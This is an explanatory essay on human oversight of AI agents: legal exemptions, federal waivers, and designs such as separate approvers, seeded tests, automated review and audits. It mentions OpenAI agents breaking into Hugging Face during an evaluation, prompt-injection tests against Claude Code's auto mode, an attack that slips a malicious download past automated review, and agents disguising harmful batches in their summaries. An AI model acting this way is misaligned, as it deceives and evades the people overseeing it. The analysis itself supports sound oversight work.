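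Delays of this length are realistic. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. That doesn't mean Anthropic skipped a review.

Internal use is only partly exempt. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for and report on its risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". But the EU code requires the most detailed reports only when a company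 places a model on the market.

Every large developer has the same discretion over how to interpret "extensively", so one that interprets it narrowly isn't clearly exempting itself. But it has a dual role, because it decides when its own safeguard begins while its staff wait to use the model.

### The case for exempting research

The AI Act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. There are good reasons for these exemptions. Researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a rule requiring a full assessment before any use would be impossible to follow. Safety researchers sometimes need a model without its usual restrictions, or one deliberately trained to misbehave. Early experiments also usually affect few people outside the laboratory. Kwon and Casper warn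 that a narrow exemption could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, while a broad one would be easy to exploit.

But research isn't always contained. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which most people would call testing. The exemption also makes less sense once a company depends on the results. A model that writes the company's production code is doing ordinary work, even if the product is another AI model and the staff call it research. Kwon and Casper say that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't count as scientific research under the Act. They suggest laws could instead be based on how a company uses a system, such as whether it relies on the system's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would still depend on the company to describe that use accurately.

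### Waivers in the US government

US federal agencies follow rules set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, an independent review, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

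Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The same officer has to "promote AI innovation, adoption, and governance", so the person who decides on exemptions is also responsible for getting the agency to use AI. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) adds that some of these officers also have an unrelated job. OMB also encourages agencies to have the official responsible for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. That official knows the work and may take the blame if the system fails, but also has the most to gain from using it.

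Several conditions limit the officer's discretion. The officer must:

1. consult other relevant officials and assess the risks of the specific system;
2. state in writing that following the rule would increase risk overall, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
3. report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days;
4. confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

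The officer can't delegate this decision. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allows, or state that it has no waivers. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum had the same two grounds for a waiver in almost identical words, although Langevin considers the newer test more permissive.

Agencies have reported very few waivers. After the April 2026 deadline for adopting the minimum practices, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified one in use. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department didn't class this tool as high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Most agencies mentioned none. Langevin found in March that the Labor Department expected to issue none, and that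 the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration hadn't disclosed whether they had any. There appears to be no published total for the whole government.

The low number doesn't show that agencies follow the rules, because a waiver is only one way to avoid them.

| Route | Who decides | How often agencies have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Waive a practice | Chief AI Officer | One known example |
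| Run a small, temporary pilot | Chief AI Officer | No count for high-impact uses |
| Declare that a use presumed high-impact isn't | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | 110 uses |

The figure of 110 comes from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reworks the 2025 data agencies gave OMB. Agencies classed another 445 uses as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched about 1,000 uses across two years of these inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

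That reason is often sound. The Energy Department, for example, removed the label from Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant. But it also gives agencies the kind of incentive that worries Green, because a system may go without testing and review if an official can say that a person makes the final decision and the AI only informs it. OMB partly anticipated this in M-25-21, which states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

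Agencies can also leave parts of the form blank. Brookings reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank doesn't prove that the agency skipped the safeguard, and some agencies have since filled in their records, including the Department of Veterans Affairs for its 90 high-impact uses in operation. But if leaving a field empty has no consequences, an official who wants to avoid a safeguard has little reason to request a waiver, which requires a written justification and annual review.

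### Military and national security exclusions

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices don't apply to intelligence agencies. Article 2 of the AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them.

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state. That settles who has the power to make the rules, but doesn't imply that the systems are safe. The recital also calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. This reason is less reassuring, because international law governs how states conduct war and does much less to regulate whether an analyst checks a model's output. The exclusion therefore leaves national governments to oversee systems that they use themselves.

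The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If police use a military surveillance system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act should apply to that use. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A government that calls a policing operation a matter of national security might avoid the Act's requirements, at least until a court rules otherwise.

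### Published and private exemptions

The AI Act's exclusions are public, so anyone can read who is exempt and why. Journalists and courts can question the reasons, and a later parliament can change the exclusions. A published reason can still be a bad one, but the beneficiaries have to defend the exemption openly, and other people in the same position can ask for the same treatment.

A private exemption avoids that scrutiny. Secrecy is sometimes justified, for example when publishing the details would show an attacker which check is missing. Even then, an agency can publish the rule for granting exemptions, count them and let an outside body see the details. The main danger of secrecy is that nobody can tell whether an exemption went to the person with the greatest need or the one with the most authority.

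M-25-21 wouldn't have covered the exception that let CISA's acting director use ChatGPT, because its waivers are for high-impact systems, not one employee's access to a chatbot. Still, an agency that grants a waiver under M-25-21 has to report its basis and scope to OMB within 30 days, whereas a senator had to write to CISA to ask for the same information about the acting director's exception.

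## Designs that do not rely on the overseer's restraint

Legislators have left most of the practical design of oversight to the organisations that use AI. The easiest design is to tell overseers to follow the rules and stay alert, but neither instruction works reliably. A more robust design would still work when the overseer is tired, hurried or keen to skip a check.

Mitchell and colleagues list such designs for AI agents. They took most of the ideas from research on other kinds of software and did not test them on people who supervise agents. They expect employers and developers will need to combine several. Some, such as enforced breaks, separate approvers and planted errors, should still help as an overseer's judgement declines, because they don't depend on that judgement. But these designs may depend on the overseer's authority, since managers who can schedule breaks can also cancel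 them.

### Approvers with no stake in the result

Role separation means having an action approved by someone who gains nothing from it. If an engineer's agent needs approval to delete old customer records, the engineer would send the request to a colleague on another team whose deadlines don't depend on it. The colleague has less reason to approve the request without reviewing it, and the engineer can't skip a review that someone else performs.

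Using a reviewer with no stake in the work does more to prevent self-exemption than to prevent inattention. The testers hired by Anthropic had no stake in the code and still approved most of the dangerous commands. The 1993 flight simulation suggests that a dedicated reviewer might do better than a colleague who fits reviews between other tasks.

Separation also means that the engineer has to wait for a colleague who knows less about the records. Mitchell and colleagues want approvers to have the expertise to judge the agent's work and no stake in it, but in a small team the only qualified person may be the one who needs the result. Two teams that approve each other's requests may also start trading favours.

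*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives a theoretical basis for separating roles. Laux borrows the idea from democratic theory that people have better grounds to trust a government whose institutions assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Juries and the separation of powers rest on that assumption. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in the public sector, and expects them to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. Rotating auditors, for example, makes them less dependent on one client but gives them less time to learn how its systems work.

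A second approver helps less than one might hope. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements, and would add a third. But if either person can block an action, the two will stop more errors than one would. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of dangerous requests would together catch 75%, though two who each catch 13.6% would catch only about 25%. Both figures would be lower if each reviewer assumed the other had checked.

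A separate approver may still hurry if the employer rewards speed, for instance with scorecards like Cigna's. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to replace targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for good oversight.

Rewarding good oversight is hard when danger is rare. In the earlier worked example, reading a request costs $1 of the reviewer's time, 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and reading catches half of those. A bonus for each catch would have to be $20,000 to cover the cost of reading. If the employer also planted harmless errors in 1 request in 100, a bonus of about $200 would be enough. The average cost to the employer would be about the same, but a careful reviewer would earn a bonus roughly every 200 requests instead of every 20,000. The employer would also need to penalise false alarms, or reviewers could collect the bonus by refusing everything.

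### Exceptions that expire

Most organisations make exceptions to their security rules, and many keep poor track of them. Barracuda's *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds* describes a survey of 200 US cybersecurity leaders that the software vendor Replica Cyber commissioned. All of their organisations had granted at least one exception in the past year. Of the leaders, 63% described the exceptions as formal, and 36% said their organisations had granted them through informal workarounds.

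Barracuda adds that senior executives get exceptions more easily and that far too many exceptions become permanent, but gives no figures for either claim. In its example of how an exception can become permanent, a marketing team gets permission to use an insecure AI tool and builds complicated workflows around it. By the time the security team finds a safer tool, switching would mean redoing all that work, so the marketing team gets another exception.

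To prevent this, an employer could record the reason, exact scope and end date of every exception, and have someone outside the requester's chain of command decide whether to grant it. In the CISA case, the decision would have gone to the parent department instead of an office that reported to the acting director. The record would also have shown whether permission to use ChatGPT covered uploading restricted documents. Laux's principles of separated powers and limited terms support this approach, although Laux applies them to auditors and institutions and doesn't discuss exceptions.

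Paperwork alone would not deter the people with the most to gain. In the worked example, someone who handles 200 requests a day saves $100 a day by skipping the check. If the exemption takes $50 worth of forms and has to be renewed every 20 working days, that person still saves $1,950 per renewal. Expiry therefore helps only if someone reconsiders each exemption and sometimes refuses to renew it. If an office renews nearly every exemption, its approvals may have become as routine as a programmer's answers to permission prompts.

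The main objection is that an outsider will be slow and won't understand the work. Employees who wait months for an answer will find workarounds, as those at the company with "shadow security" did. An employer could reduce the harm by granting urgent requests automatically for one day and reviewing them afterwards. It could also publish how long decisions take and how often each rank's requests succeed, which would expose an office that is slow or favours executives.

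None of this makes a reviewer more attentive, because it controls who escapes a check and not how well anyone performs it.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A reviewer who faces 200 requests a day may do better with ten decisions that deserve thought. In what Mitchell and colleagues call batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes at once. The employer also specifies in advance which actions the agent must never take without asking.

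The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes how governments and companies choose which AI agent actions to restrict. Singapore's framework for agents calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits. OpenAI gave its Operator agent three levels of restriction: it asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

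Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but fewer prompts alone did not make people in Yan's experiment noticeably more careful. The benefit of reviewing plans may therefore come more from giving people something they can judge than from interrupting them less often.

Giving reviewers fewer decisions could make some of them worse. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that overloaded and bored reviewers need almost opposite remedies. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. Overloaded reviewers like these would benefit from supervising fewer systems at once. Bored reviewers may need more to do. For example, a radiologist who signs off scans that software has already read could also read some scans without help.

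Batches of agent actions are safest when someone can undo them. Bengio and colleagues report a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them all at once. An agent still needs approval before it sends an email or makes a payment, because a reviewer can't undo those later.

When one decision covers more actions, a reviewer's mistake also lets more through, and the reviewer may have to rely on the agent's own summary of what it did. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by making a harmful batch look harmless in its summary. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using software to compare the summary with the raw log of the agent's actions, but the reviewer then depends on that comparison too.

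### Automated review and its settings

An automated check such as Claude Code's auto mode can handle routine decisions and leave the high-stakes ones to people. It addresses inattention because its catch rate doesn't fall over a long session. It may also reduce exemptions by removing the friction that leads people to seek them. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

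Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested the check by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of these actions it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the tests to find weaknesses, so neither figure is the miss rate in everyday use.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models provided most of the protection and the test is little evidence of what auto mode added.

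Willison (2026), an independent software commentator, agrees that automated review is better than constant approvals but wants more outside confirmation. Willison describes an attack that might get past any such check because each step looks like something a programmer would ordinarily do. A software package comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests, but the download tool is malicious and copies the user's data.

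Willison prefers to run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause serious harm. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if the reviewer is inattentive or the check is weak. Anthropic calls this kind of isolation safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. According to Vorwerck, a manager at Garner Health made a similar complaint about keeping lists of approved commands by hand.

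With automated review, it also matters who can change the settings. In Claude Code, a user can switch modes with a keystroke. An administrator can change the mode for the whole organisation, or add actions that the check must block even if a user requests them. Auto mode therefore still relies partly on restraint when the overseer is an ordinary user, and almost completely when the overseer is an administrator.

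Singapore's guidance recommends that emergency stops run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. The same idea could protect a safeguard from a hurried overseer. A company could keep the safeguard's settings where the people who use the agents can't edit them, require a second department to approve changes, and log each one.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. Developers would then no longer be the only judges of their own agents. But the certificate would describe only the agent, so an employer could still give a certified agent too much access.

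### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to anchor on it. Designers can prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think when they make a decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

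| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without a forcing step. The second row matters most for a safeguard, because the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors.

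The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short delay. The AI was also wrong on a quarter of the questions, far more often than a good coding agent proposes something destructive, and a poor choice of ingredient had no real consequences.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people caught the AI's errors best in the designs they liked and trusted least. But the average differences were small. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with a forcing step and 3.78 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

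Even mild dislike of a forcing step could matter at work, where people can look for ways to avoid it. A 30-second delay on each of 200 daily requests would take 100 minutes a day. A step meant to reduce inattention could therefore encourage overseers to exempt themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

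Judging first also suits some work better than others. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's, but a programmer who had to write each command first would hardly need the agent. The programmer could instead list the files the agent should change, and then look at its plan. Software could highlight any file in the plan that isn't on the list, and the list would remain as a record for auditors.

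### Planted errors and later audits

Every remedy so far could fail without anyone noticing. A seeded test, which plants known errors among real work, can show whether a reviewer is still catching errors. The employer has to make sure that nothing dangerous runs if the reviewer approves a planted error.

Suppose an employer plants 20 errors over several weeks and flags any reviewer who catches five or fewer. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *r*, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of a flag is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 5, of

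C(20, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 20.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2% |
| 30% | about 42% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | just over 95% |

The test separates good reviewers from very poor ones, but someone in between has a roughly even chance of being flagged. Over ten such tests, someone who catches half of all errors has about a 19% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A flag should therefore lead to a second test, a break or retraining, not straight to a penalty.

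Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be alert or inattentive for a whole day, and catches every error on alert days and none on the others. This reviewer also catches half of all errors in the long run, but if the employer plants five errors on each of four days, the test will flag the reviewer 31% of the time, instead of the 2% expected under independence. Spreading the errors across more days would reduce the difference.

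Planting errors also changes the performance it is meant to measure. If 1 request in 100 contains a planted error and 1 in 10,000 is really dangerous, reviewers will meet something suspicious about a hundred times as often as before. That may keep them alert, as unreliable automation seems to have done in the flight simulation. This helps while the planting continues, but the result would overstate how well reviewers perform without it.

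Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted error is an obvious command to delete a folder, reviewers can catch them all and still miss subtler dangers. Mitchell and colleagues warn more generally that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim to do well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Employers could base the planted errors on real incidents and replace them often, though that takes skilled work.

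Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data in performance reviews. That would give reviewers a reason to warn one another about the tests. An employer could limit the harm by telling staff that tests take place, reporting most results by team, and keeping individual scores away from line managers.

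By reviewing real decisions afterwards, auditors can find approvals that nobody thought about and discover who turned a check off, so audits address both inattention and self-exemption. However, random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare dangers. If 1 approved request in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Auditors would do better to examine irreversible actions, exceptions and changes to settings.

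An audit also comes too late to prevent the harm it finds.

### The case for dropping routine approval

If people catch so little, perhaps they should stop approving routine actions. Anthropic's researchers argue that requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. They would focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. They also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it.

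The evidence for this position is fairly strong where an automated check already covers the action. In Anthropic's study, the testers' decisions would have added almost nothing to auto mode's catch rate. A prompt that adds so little still takes time the user could spend reviewing a plan or finished work, and it may leave managers thinking somebody is checking.

An agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain will not ask when it is confidently wrong. Every customer of a product may also rely on the same automated check, so an attacker who finds a way past it can try the same trick on all of them, whereas a thousand human reviewers won't all make the same mistake.

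These objections are strongest against dropping approval for irreversible actions. When an automated check covers a routine action and someone can undo it, approval by a tired user seems to add little. But the evidence doesn't support dropping approval with nothing in its place, as in bypass mode.

### Whether better-aligned models need less oversight

A more ambitious argument is that oversight will matter less as developers get better at making models do what people want. In principle, this is true of many individual checks. In the worked example, reading requests stopped being worthwhile once fewer than 1 in 25,000 was dangerous. The attacks by Trajectory Labs very rarely succeeded, even without auto mode, which suggests that better models can reduce at least one kind of danger.

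Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances that would make oversight unnecessary. They also argue that any agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They want developers to check users' approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was, because careless approvals could distort training.

That reply answers the claim that oversight will become unnecessary well, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that better models need less oversight. Bengio and colleagues partly accept the modest claim when they recommend using an agent's record to decide when to relax approvals.

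It is hard to know when the record is good enough. With a perfect reviewer, it would take about 75,000 requests in a row without a dangerous one to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 25,000. With a reviewer who notices only 13.6% of dangerous requests, it would take about 550,000 in a row with none caught. Weak oversight therefore makes it harder to show that an agent needs less oversight. Seeded tests would help by showing how strong the evidence from a clean record is. A new version of the model could behave differently and might require a new count.

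Better models may also make the remaining oversight more expensive. Hallsworth mentions a paper arguing that paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. The bonus calculation gives one possible reason, since the bonus needed to make reading worthwhile would rise from $20,000 to $200,000 if dangerous requests became ten times rarer.

### Remedies that an overseer can switch off

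An overseer who controls one of these remedies can defeat it, often without formally abolishing it.

| Remedy | How an overseer in control could defeat it | Who could control it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approver | Appoint a subordinate who won't refuse | Another department |
| Pay that doesn't reward approval | Introduce a new output target | The board or a parent body |
| Expiring exceptions | Renew their own | An office outside their chain of command |
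| Fewer, larger decisions | Widen what the agent may do without asking | A risk team that gains nothing from speed |
| Automated review | Change the mode or its rules | Two departments acting together |
| Judging first | Disable the step, or type anything to get past it | The same two departments, with spot checks on the answers |
| Seeded tests | Find out which errors are planted, or cancel the test | An independent tester |
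| Later audits | Choose the auditor or the sample | An outside auditor who picks the sample |

Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. A log can show that a manager turned off automated review. But if the manager types a meaningless first answer to reach the AI's suggestion, the log shows that they completed the step, and someone has to read the answer to find out that it is meaningless.

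The log is the control that most needs protection from the overseer. Even when every other remedy has failed, an auditor with a complete record can find out that someone renewed an exception or cancelled a test. If the overseer can edit the record, the auditor may see nothing wrong. Limits on what an agent can access are similarly vulnerable. They hold even when nobody is paying attention, but someone with the authority can widen them.

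Outsiders who can judge requests from the person at the top are also hard to find. A chief executive can send a junior manager's request to another department, but every department reports to the chief executive. The chief executive's own requests for exceptions would have to go to a body with independent authority, such as a board committee, a parent department or a regulator. That body would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a bad request, and nothing to gain from approving it.
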